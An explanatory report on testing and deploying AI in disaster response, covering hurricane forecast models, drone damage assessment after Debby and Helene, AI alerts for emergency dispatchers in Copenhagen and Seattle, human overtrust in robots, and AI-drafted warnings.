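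Other AI models haven't caught up with Google's. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Up to early September 2026, Google's model was as accurate as the official forecasts on intensity, and a weighted combination of several models beat both, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

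### What a few storms can prove

In October 2026, Google's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed toward Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The forecast was impressive, but it tested the model on only one storm.

The limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate after *n* flawless tests is an approximation. The exact limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *n* independent storms without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%:

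*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 storms, the limit is 13.9%, so a model with no failures in the test could still fail in about one storm in seven. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 storms without a failure, or 473 with one failure. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and at that rate 299 would take 23 years. Counting hurricane-strength storms worldwide would shorten this to about seven years, judging by the four seasons that Chalumeau and colleagues used, but developers replace their models much sooner than that.

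Showing that one model is usually better than another takes far fewer storms than measuring how often a model's forecasts are badly wrong. If WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble were equally good at predicting storm positions, the chance of WeatherNext 2 winning at least 37 of 41 independent comparisons would be about one in 20 million. The 2025 result is therefore strong evidence that WeatherNext 2 is usually better, but weak evidence about how often its forecasts are badly wrong.

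Testers can't solve the problem by counting images instead of storms, because images from one storm share the same satellite, light, building styles and type of damage. If the model mistakes blue tarpaulins for intact roofs, it will make that mistake all over town. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a set of images is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the number per storm and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same storm. If *ρ* is only 0.05, then 20,000 images from 20 storms are equivalent to about 390 independent trials, and 20,000 images from one storm are equivalent to about 20. The 2026 damage competition tested models on 13,384 buildings, but the effective sample size for predicting their performance in the next disaster is closer to two.

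Weather datasets can also draw many data points from a few events. The National Hurricane Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered just 13 storms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may count one event many times. At 45° latitude, a heat wave 1,000 km across covers about 1,800 of their grid cells. If it broke the record in each cell once a day for five days, it would add about 9,000 records, so 18 such heat waves could account for all the heat records of 2020.

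Collecting past disasters from around the world helps, but some kinds are still scarce. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) assembled a public set of extreme events from 2020 to 2024, but found too few major freezes for robust comparisons. They also included less extreme cases, because a model that predicts disaster every day would get a perfect score on a test made up only of disasters. Zhang and colleagues guarded against the same problem by also comparing forecasts when both models had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

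### Intervals with a stated coverage

When a model's forecasts aren't reliably accurate, conformal prediction can show how far off they may be. It works with any model, using the errors on past cases left out of training, called calibration cases, to turn forecasts into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability.

Suppose a flood model's largest error in predicting the peak levels of 19 calibration floods was 0.8 meters, and it predicts a peak of 4.6 meters for a new flood. If the new flood is like the other 19, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 0.8 meters. The interval from 3.8 to 5.4 meters therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the true peak. With only 18 calibration floods, the chance of a new largest error would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so no finite interval could guarantee 95%. A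 99% interval requires at least 99 calibration floods.

The calculation adds almost no delay in an emergency, but *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets an agency might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the agency's own set gives intervals with less than 90% coverage. The paper also offers a way to make high-confidence intervals for river flow from limited data. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate how large errors beyond those already seen might be. The method therefore relies on an assumption about the pattern of large errors to make up for some of the missing data.

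Conformal prediction also assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of disaster breaks this assumption, as does an attacker who manipulates the inputs. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), for example, 90% intervals for weather-related power outages covered 86.1% of all test events but only 47.6% of those caused by tropical cyclones. Three major hurricanes hit the US mainland in the test year, after none in the calibration year.

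Calibrating separately for each type of hazard raised the coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2%, a large improvement but still short of 90%. In practice, the system would also have to identify the hazard type from the forecast. Another remedy is to weight the calibration cases to match the current mix of hazards. If hurricanes made up 10% of past events and now make up 30%, each past hurricane gets triple weight. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this requires knowing or estimating how the mix has changed. Weighting can't account for a hazard that has never occurred before, because there are no past cases to weight.

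An agency could partly avoid this problem by calibrating the model during the disaster. Crews could measure the water depth at 19 places chosen at random within the flooded area and compare the measurements with the model's map. The errors would give a valid 95% interval for another random place in the same flood, even if the flood was unlike any before it. But the crews would have to reach all 19 places, because if they measured only where the roads were still passable, the interval might be far too narrow for the deepest water.

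### Synthetic disasters

Because real disasters are scarce, researchers also train models on artificial ones and test whether they work on real events. *TellusLoom* (2026) used models trained on computer-generated landscapes to find destroyed buildings in four real disasters, without any damage labels. The test covered 156,408 buildings, of which 5,963 had been destroyed. The models picked up useful signs of damage that complemented those found by a model trained on real labels, but their performance varied between disasters. They were also given the outline of every building, which responders may not have.

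A less ambitious approach is to train models on a mix of real and artificial images. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) cites work by Le and colleagues in which models trained on such a mix could outperform models trained only on real satellite images. Developers should judge artificial images by whether they improve a model's performance, not by how realistic they look, because a generator can produce convincing rubble but be wrong about which buildings tend to collapse.

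Artificial images are especially useful for testing one suspected weakness at a time, because few real disasters would isolate it so clearly. After an earthquake, damaged buildings often stand close together, so a model may learn to judge a building by its neighbors. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) investigates this with 1,466 artificial images based on the 2018 earthquake in Palu, Indonesia. Each image places a single damaged building in a scene photographed before the earthquake, so a model that relies on the neighbors will classify the building as intact.

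Researchers can start from a real storm and simulate a worse one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the initial conditions that would make it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The search resembles the attack on GenCast, but its purpose is to find a plausible disaster. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and the method also worked on four other hurricanes.

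Emergency planners can use such a storm to rehearse an evacuation. It is less suitable for testing an AI forecast, because the weather model that produced the storm may have the same errors the test is meant to find. A physics-based simulation would be a more independent source. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, and cite evidence that the AI model FourCastNet forecasts tropical cyclones much better when it has been trained on some. This evidence makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that simulated storms would improve forecasts of real record-breaking events.

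Simulated storms also can't count toward the 299 needed to put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. A thousand successes would limit the rate only for storms from the same simulator. Failures are more informative, because developers can look for the same mistake in real events held out of training. Developers can also alter the records of real events to mimic problems that disasters are known to cause, for example by deleting half the gauges from the records of a past flood. This tests how well a model works with missing data, using real water levels from the remaining gauges.

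## Evidence from drone damage assessment after two hurricanes

A real disaster may bring problems that testers did not think to simulate. In 2024, a team from Texas A&M University ran its damage-assessment system, now called CLARKE, for emergency agencies in Florida and Pennsylvania after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first known use of machine learning on drone images to assess damage during a disaster response, though others had already used satellite images.

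### From flight to report

Florida's drone task force, FL-UAS1, flew its missions for its own purposes, and the model processed whichever images were suitable. The drone photographs an area from above, and mapping software stitches the photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The team then adds building outlines from an existing source, such as Microsoft's public collection. The model gives each pixel a damage label, and the software adds up the labels inside each outline to choose one for the whole building: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or unclassified. The software then turns the labels into maps, counts and lists for emergency managers.

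| Place and date (2024) | Aircraft | Ground covered by one pixel | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida, August 6 (Debby) | Drone | 4.51 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania, August 16 (Debby) | Crewed aircraft | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida, September 27 (Helene) | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida, September 28 (Helene) | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the model labeled 415 buildings in Florida, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene. The researchers inspected all the results before passing them on. *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini and Gottron) reports that the Florida State Emergency Response Team and the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency used the results in their responses.

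The evidence covers only three drone flights and one crewed flight, and it comes from the people who built the system. They did not measure how many of the labels were correct. They acknowledge that they had no meaningful measurements of the system's impact, so nobody knows whether the labels led to better decisions.

### An image too small for the model

The Dekle Beach image was much coarser than the others because the crew had shrunk it to send it over a weak connection. A roof 10 meters wide spans about 600 pixels at Mayo's resolution but only 40 at Dekle Beach's. A half-meter hole in the roof spans 30 pixels at Mayo's resolution and two at Dekle Beach's. Shrinking the image was sensible for emergency managers viewing it themselves, because they could see the area sooner, but the model had been trained on much finer images.

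The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. After the crews had gone home, the researchers obtained the full-resolution image and ran the model again. The new labels differed from the first for 82.6% of the buildings (38 of 46). If the model had picked one of its five labels at random for each building, about 80% would have differed. Unlike the image experiments described earlier, this case involved no attack on the model.

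The 415 buildings apparently include those at Dekle Beach, because the data total reported for Helene includes the shrunken file. If so, at most about 370 of the labels could have reached emergency managers during the response.

### Outlines in the wrong place

Building outlines often don't line up with drone images, because both contain position errors. If an outline lies partly over a lawn, the software counts the lawn's pixels as part of the house. The size and direction of the misalignment vary within one image, so moving all the outlines together doesn't align them. At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 adjustments by hand to align 46 outlines, moving them by about 31 pixels on average.

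They then compared the model's labels before and after the correction, using the full-resolution image both times. The labels differed for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1%). In one example from Pennsylvania, six of seven labels changed.

When two labels for the same building differ, at least one must be wrong, so the runs with corrected and uncorrected outlines together contained at least 18 wrong labels out of 92, or about 20%. For the two resolutions, the minimum is 38 of 92, or 41%. The comparison doesn't show which label is wrong, so it doesn't give the error rate of either run. For example, if the corrected outlines gave the right label for eight of the 18 buildings, the uncorrected ones were right for five, and both were wrong for the other five, misalignment would have reduced the number of correct labels by only three, although 18 had changed. The 28 labels that stayed the same could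 also be wrong.

In their deployment paper, Manzini and colleagues nevertheless say that misalignment reduced the model's performance by at least 39.1%. Measuring such a reduction would require comparing the model's labels with correct ones, which they did in a separate test on 4,092 buildings from four disasters held out of training. The model's macro F1 score was 0.554 with aligned outlines and 0.524 without, a loss of about 5%. This score combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages the five labels equally. Random guessing scored 0.175. The Dekle Beach outlines may have been unusually far off, so the loss there could have been larger, but nobody has measured it.

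### A day to reach the model

The model took about 18 minutes to assess the 415 buildings, but the images took about a day to reach the researchers after they heard that a crew had collected them. A model ten times as fast would have saved about 16 minutes out of more than 24 hours.

Drone crews had to share limited satellite and cellular connections, and their other work took priority over sending images. At 10 megabits a second, the 14.1 gigabytes from Branford would take just over three hours to send, so a slow connection alone may not explain the whole day's delay. After Helene, someone carried one of the stitched images to emergency managers by hand, and the researchers couldn't run the model on it until the crews had left the field. In Pennsylvania, the researchers had to download the 456 gigabytes through a web browser, which would take about ten hours even at 100 megabits a second.

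In Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), Thomas Manzini, one of the developers, says the system delivers damage assessments "in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours." This fairly describes the step the model replaces, but in 2024 an emergency manager still had to wait about a day for the images to reach the model.

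Even when the results arrived, some people couldn't open them. The researchers first supplied files for mapping software, but during Debby the emergency operations center had only one mapping specialist available, who was soon overloaded. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses. These formats made the labels easier to use but may have made alignment errors harder to notice, because a spreadsheet doesn't show that an outline is in the wrong place.

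### How responders used the maps

The team also used a model that labels roads as clear, partly affected or totally affected, for instance by water or fallen trees. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, talked with responders who had used it after the two hurricanes. The responders immediately inspected roads marked as damaged to see whether their vehicles could get through. They largely ignored the "clear" labels because there were so many. A false alarm therefore led to a short inspection, but a blocked road marked as clear could go unnoticed until a crew reached it.

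Treating a "clear" label as a guarantee would have been a mistake. In tests on disasters held out of training, the model's F1 score was 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for totally affected roads and only 0.005 for partly affected roads, which it almost never identified correctly.

Responders also accepted more errors when results came early, and they named no level of accuracy that would always be acceptable. This makes sense because a poor map is most useful when there is no other map, and it loses its value once crews have driven the roads. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that emergency managers in Florida tabletop exercises were open to 50% accuracy if they had the results within a day. That accuracy provides some information when a model chooses among five damage levels, but it may be no better than random guessing when the only options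 are "damaged" and "undamaged."

The exercises support the conclusion that emergency managers are willing to use current models, which is narrower than Manzini's conclusion in the same article that the models are good enough for use in disasters. Managers may be willing partly because they pay little attention to accuracy. When the researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, only one question was about how the model was evaluated. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterward, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no.

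### Checks before the labels go out

Software could easily have caught some of the failures in 2024. The training images ranged from about 1.8 to 12.7 cm per pixel, and a stitched image's file normally records its resolution, so software could have rejected the 25.3 cm image from Dekle Beach before the model ran. The 1.65 cm image from Mayo was slightly too fine, which is less serious because software can shrink it. Enlarging a coarse image doesn't restore the lost detail, so the check should use the coarsest resolution the image had at any point before it reached the model.

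To check alignment, someone could look at 20 building outlines chosen at random from across the image. If a tenth of all outlines were misaligned with their buildings, the sample would include at least one of them 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The person could then correct the outlines in the area around any misaligned one, or mark the labels there as unreliable if there was no time.

The software could also use disagreement as a warning by shifting every outline by a meter in several directions and marking any building whose label changes. It would probably not have to run the model again, only add up the same pixel labels inside the shifted outlines. A person could then check the marked buildings first. A label that never changes may still be wrong, so people would still need to check the unmarked buildings.

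CLARKE's developers have adapted it to run on a standard laptop without a connection, so a crew could run the model at the disaster site without first sending the large images. The crew could then send the small list of labels with a small picture of each building. At 100 kilobytes a picture, 415 buildings would need about 42 megabytes, which would take 34 seconds to send at 10 megabits a second. The crew would still need time during a busy operation to stitch the images and run the model.

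The small pictures matter because a qualified person still has to review the results, and reviewers who can't travel with every crew can inspect the pictures remotely. In *Inside the Drone-Powered ‘Magic Box’ for Emergency Management* (Magill, 2025), Manzini calls the system "early beta" and says the team would want to be involved in any deployment.

These checks would not have caught every problem. The Pennsylvania images had a suitable resolution, but the model did poorly on them, probably because its training data contained no mountainous regions. Before relying on the model in terrain its training data didn't cover, an agency should have someone label a few dozen buildings by hand and compare those labels with the model's output.

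### The 2026 exercise

In May 2026, Florida State University ran a full-scale exercise in which drone crews flew in their home areas and sent their images to a central team in Tallahassee. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nine stitched images from Florida and Missouri. The researchers had replaced the building model with a newer design since the hurricanes, so the results don't measure the accuracy of the 2024 labels.

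Transmission was again the slowest part of the process. Sending an image took around an hour, though nobody recorded exact times. The models took 3.5 minutes on average. The communication networks were intact, so delays would probably be longer in a real disaster.

Misalignment again caused problems, this time mainly for roads. The road model marked 35.3% of the 50.5 km of road as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. It flagged about 17.8 km when only about 2.5 km was damaged, so at least 15 km of the warnings were false. Responders may tolerate some false alarms, but inspecting this many would take up much of the time the map was supposed to save. Shadows and dark asphalt also caused errors. The model's developers had concluded from the two hurricanes that it was useful early in a disaster, but after the exercise they judged it not ready for operational use.

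The researchers describe the building model as mature, mainly because it labeled 83.4% of 320 buildings correctly. (They report this as a micro F1 score, which equals accuracy when each building gets one label.) But only 31 of the buildings were damaged, so labeling every building "no damage" would have been about 90% accurate. The model mislabeled about 53 buildings, so even if it got all 31 damaged ones wrong, at least 22 of its errors were on undamaged buildings.

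The exercise therefore can't show how well the real model recognizes damage. The developers say that this is true of exercises in general, so it is hard to justify their calling the building model mature. They also report that the model transferred well to Missouri, but the images showed so little damage that this mostly means the model didn't mislabel unfamiliar landscapes as damaged.

The building outlines needed no manual correction this time, an improvement over Dekle Beach. Most of the building errors the developers describe had other causes. The model labeled some large commercial buildings "unclassified," probably because its training data contained few of them. Long shadows in the early morning or late afternoon also caused errors. Crews can reduce the shadow problem by flying near midday or under cloud, if the emergency allows them to wait. Three of the nine images had finer resolution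 than any in the training collection, so a strict resolution check would have rejected or downsampled them. One of these had the worst road results and another had some of the best, so resolution doesn't obviously explain the errors.

By November 2026, the developers had trained 125 responders from 63 agencies. In their October paper on the exercise, Manzini and colleagues still list Debby and Helene as the system's operational deployments and say Florida was ready to use the building model in the 2026 season. They know of only one other operational system for assessing damage from drone images, which Spanish researchers used on four stitched images after the 2024 Valencia floods. CSIC (2025), Spain's national research council, says the drone flights there helped responders find dozens of cars that the water had swept away, but gives no accuracy figures.

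Florida could fill the largest gap in this evidence by sending inspectors to 100 randomly chosen buildings after the next hurricane and comparing their findings with the model's labels. That would measure overall accuracy to within about ten percentage points. Estimating how many destroyed buildings the model misses would require a separate sample of destroyed buildings, chosen without using the model's labels.

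## Trials with dispatchers, evacuees and readers of warnings

After the 2024 hurricanes, images took about a day to reach the damage model, so having someone check the results for a few minutes added little delay. A dispatcher on an emergency call has only seconds. In both situations, agencies often offer the assurance that a human makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how people respond to a machine's advice under pressure.

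### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, a bystander can keep some blood flowing by pressing on the patient's chest (CPR). Many bystanders start CPR only if the dispatcher recognizes the cardiac arrest and tells them what to do. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

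*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI could help dispatchers in Copenhagen, who are nurses and paramedics. The model analyzed the words spoken in each call and updated its estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen.

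Over 16 months in 2018 and 2019, the model flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed. Another 57,000 calls came in while the model was down because its servers were too small. The researchers randomized 5,242 of the flagged calls, showing the alert in 2,581 and suppressing it in 2,661. They then excluded calls that a national registry did not confirm as cardiac arrests, along with smaller groups such as repeat calls, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

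| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, which was impossible because dispatchers who saw no alert already recognized 90.5% of these arrests.

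The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognized the arrest 20 seconds later, while those in the other group recognized it 22 seconds after the suppressed alert would have appeared.

### Why good alerts did not help

Of all 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0%, and dispatchers recognized 77.5%. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognized 54 more arrests.

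Acting on every alert would have caused many false alarms, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognized, which may be worthwhile on a quiet night but not when other patients are waiting.

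A likely reason dispatchers made so little use of the alerts is that four out of five were wrong and dispatchers had no quick way to tell which. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no explanation for its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues also think, in hindsight, that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The number of alerts probably wasn't the reason, since the center showed about five a day, or one for every 65 calls the model processed.

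The trial did not compare survival, but faster recognition might not have saved many lives anyway. Dispatchers recognized more than 90% of the cardiac arrests in both groups but gave CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds, and the instructions began on average about 50 seconds after recognition. An agency might gain more by getting dispatchers to give instructions more often and sooner.

A Swedish study by Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, also from 2021, tested a model on recordings of 851 cardiac arrest calls. The model recognized 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, but over the whole call the two were almost equal (86% and 84%). The study supports the Copenhagen finding that a model can recognize arrests sooner than dispatchers. No dispatcher saw the alerts, so the study couldn't test whether alerts help dispatchers recognize arrests, which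 the Copenhagen trial had failed to show.

### Seattle's prompts to transfer callers

Seattle's fire department uses AI prompts to find callers who may not need an ambulance right away, whereas in Copenhagen an alert was a reason to send more help. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation for The Seattle Times, reports that the department introduced live prompts in December 2023. The software comes from Corti, the Danish company whose model Copenhagen had tested. It analyzes every medical 911 call and, when a problem seems minor, suggests that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation or order an ambulance.

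Corti announced in 2024 that transfers had risen by 50%, citing Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not. He nevertheless told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

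A rise in transfers suggests that dispatchers follow the prompts, though this is uncertain without a comparison group. The rise doesn't show whether they transferred the right callers. According to assistant chief Chris Lombard, the department had no figures to share in May 2026 on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

The city does not track how long callers wait for ambulances that the nurses order, so the department may not find out about wrong transfers, and dispatchers may not learn which prompts to distrust. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told a council meeting that tracking such calls was up to the contractor (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). In 2022, a 71-year-old woman waited more than 10 hours after a dispatcher transferred her, and was later found dead in her apartment. The live prompts did not exist then, so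 AI played no part in her case, but it shows how serious a wrong transfer could be.

In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government advised the fire department to reduce the risk of bias from using AI on 911 calls and to plan to share details with the public. Her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere," according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete.

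The concern is plausible because, as Scoggins told the council, the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone, all of which can differ with an accent or a speech disability. A transcription error could also remove the one phrase that made a call sound serious.

The department and Corti have both stressed that people remain in charge. Lombard said dispatchers have ultimate authority and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and Corti said its role is to support trained dispatchers, not to override them. Scoggins repeated in September that the final decision belongs to the dispatcher, though KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a gap in oversight. These replies do not establish whether the prompts are equally accurate for all callers, or whether dispatchers notice when a prompt is wrong.

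Officials said in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the program. The most informative design would copy Copenhagen's, withholding a random half of the prompts and counting how many flagged callers needed an emergency ambulance within a day. The researchers would need about 3,800 flagged calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 2% to 3%. Detecting the same rise among callers with one accent would take as many flagged calls from those callers alone, so Seattle might have to combine its data with other cities'.

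### Following a robot through smoke

The Copenhagen dispatchers gained little from advice that was usually better than their own judgment at catching cardiac arrests. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes a well-known experiment in which people instead followed a robot they had good reason to doubt.

Each of 26 participants first followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participants had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it make mistakes.

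With 13 out of 13, the true share among similar people in the same setting is probably at least 79% (0.05^(1/13)). But the participants were mostly young university students, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' doubts: participants may have realized they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016).

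The team ran smaller follow-up tests in which the robot failed in other ways. People stopped following it only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some obeyed when it directed them toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Their obedience is harder to explain as a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar exit, though politeness and trust in the experimenters could still account for it.

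A newer study avoids some of these problems by recording people's judgments before they received advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues briefly showed participants images in a simulated drone mission and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, which made them much less accurate. Because the advice was random, they could not have been deferring to better information. The task was a simulation with uncertain images, so it doesn't show how a trained drone pilot would behave.

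The dispatchers may have behaved differently because they had other evidence. They were talking to the caller, had handled many such calls and had seen the software give false alerts. The evacuees had little to go on except one robot in a smoke-filled hallway. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that people are better at checking a system when they have evidence besides its output.

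### How many seconds a second opinion needs

People are also more likely to correct an AI when they have more time. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies, including experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Participants disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25, so even with more time they accepted a third of them. The task was unrelated to disasters, so the exact figures won't carry over to a dispatch center.

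Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Combined with explanations, this reduced anchoring and made decisions more accurate. In a disaster, however, the rule could leave reviewers the least time for the unfamiliar cases that most need checking, because models tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. An agency could instead base the extra time on warning signs that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a new type of hazard or a missing sensor.

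Another option is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. That would reduce anchoring on the answer and show how often the reviewer and the AI disagree. It takes longer, though, and the Holbrook experiment suggests that people still defer to the AI after making their own judgment.

### Warnings drafted by language models

Human approval can also fail when the approver has enough time but too little expertise. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a meteorologist in Alabama noticed that a county emergency manager had published a graphic of dangerous winds threatening the coast. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that the manager had made the inaccurate graphic with a chatbot to draw attention to the risk. The manager decided to publish it but apparently could not judge the meteorology.

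Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but the experts Bittle spoke to think many already do. One reason is that people also write poor warnings, using jargon and leaving out facts they assume the public already knows. A fair test would therefore compare AI drafts with what an agency's own staff write under pressure, not with a perfect warning.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that turns hazard data into personal advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. A language model drafts the advice. Software then filters out forbidden content, labels the draft with its data sources and uncertainty, and compares its numbers and places with the underlying risk estimate. If the confidence is too low or the draft breaks a rule, a city employee has to review it.

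Lim reports a study in which 52 participants rated their mental workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 41.2 with Climate RADAR and 58.7 with generic alerts. In a separate simulation of conventional text alerts, such as "Flood risk in your area," only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. These results are good evidence for specific advice but weaker evidence for AI, because an alert that names the streets at risk and the nearest shelter would probably work better than a generic one whoever wrote it. To isolate the AI's contribution, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts.

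City staff in Lim's pilot project gave the system an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 5 after it began recording the data and model version behind each recommendation. These records help investigators trace errors. But as the evacuation experiment shows, high trust is useful only if the advice deserves it. Neither the trust rating nor the Alabama case measures how often AI-written warnings are wrong or incomplete. An agency could start to measure this by having a model redraft 300 past warnings and asking experts to check every fact. Even if the experts found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%.

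Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A draft warning might read, "Flooding expected near the river tonight. Move to higher ground." Every word may be true, but the draft doesn't name the sender, the streets or the time by which people should leave. A template prevents this by requiring an entry for each item. Software can copy the streets and times from the approved evacuation order, and the language model can put the rest in plain words or translate it. But a template may have no field for something unusual, such as a bridge that has just collapsed.

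Templates also make human approval faster. A 360-character phone alert has about 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Checking each street against a map could take several minutes, but if the streets come directly from the order, the approver only has to confirm that the order is the right one. Translations remain a problem, because an officer who reads only English can't approve a warning in Vietnamese. Professional translators could approve the fixed sentences before the season, leaving only names and times to fill in.

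Lim's rule for human review would let a wrong draft go out unread if it passed the automatic checks with high confidence. That may be acceptable for a reminder to drink water during a heat wave, but reviewing an evacuation order is usually worth the few minutes it takes, unless a fire is already at the edge of town.

### The load of false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than its reviewers can handle. Suppose a fire agency has 1,000 cameras and software that checks one image from each every minute, or 1.44 million images a day. If the software wrongly reports smoke in 0.01% of them, it raises 144 false alarms a day, or one every 10 minutes.

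If the cameras also catch two real fires a day, only 2 of the 146 daily alarms, about 1.4%, are real. A watcher who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 98% of the time but would miss every fire. By comparison, 17.8% of the alerts in Copenhagen were correct, and dispatchers there made little use of them.

At two minutes per alarm, the work would take less than five hours a day, which one person per shift could handle if the alarms came evenly. They won't, because fog, dust or low sun can affect many cameras at once. If 30 alarms arrive together, the last one waits almost an hour. An attacker who could trigger such a burst might use it to delay the discovery of a real fire.

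The table compares some remedies. The figures assume that each camera catches 90% of visible fires.

| Remedy | False alarms a day | Added delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require smoke in two images in a row | Fewer, depending on the cause | 1 minute | A cloud is still there a minute later |
| Require a second camera to agree | 0.014 if errors are independent | Up to 1 minute | The pair catches only 81% of fires |
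| Raise the threshold to cut false alarms tenfold | 14 | Until the smoke is thicker | Faint smoke goes unreported |
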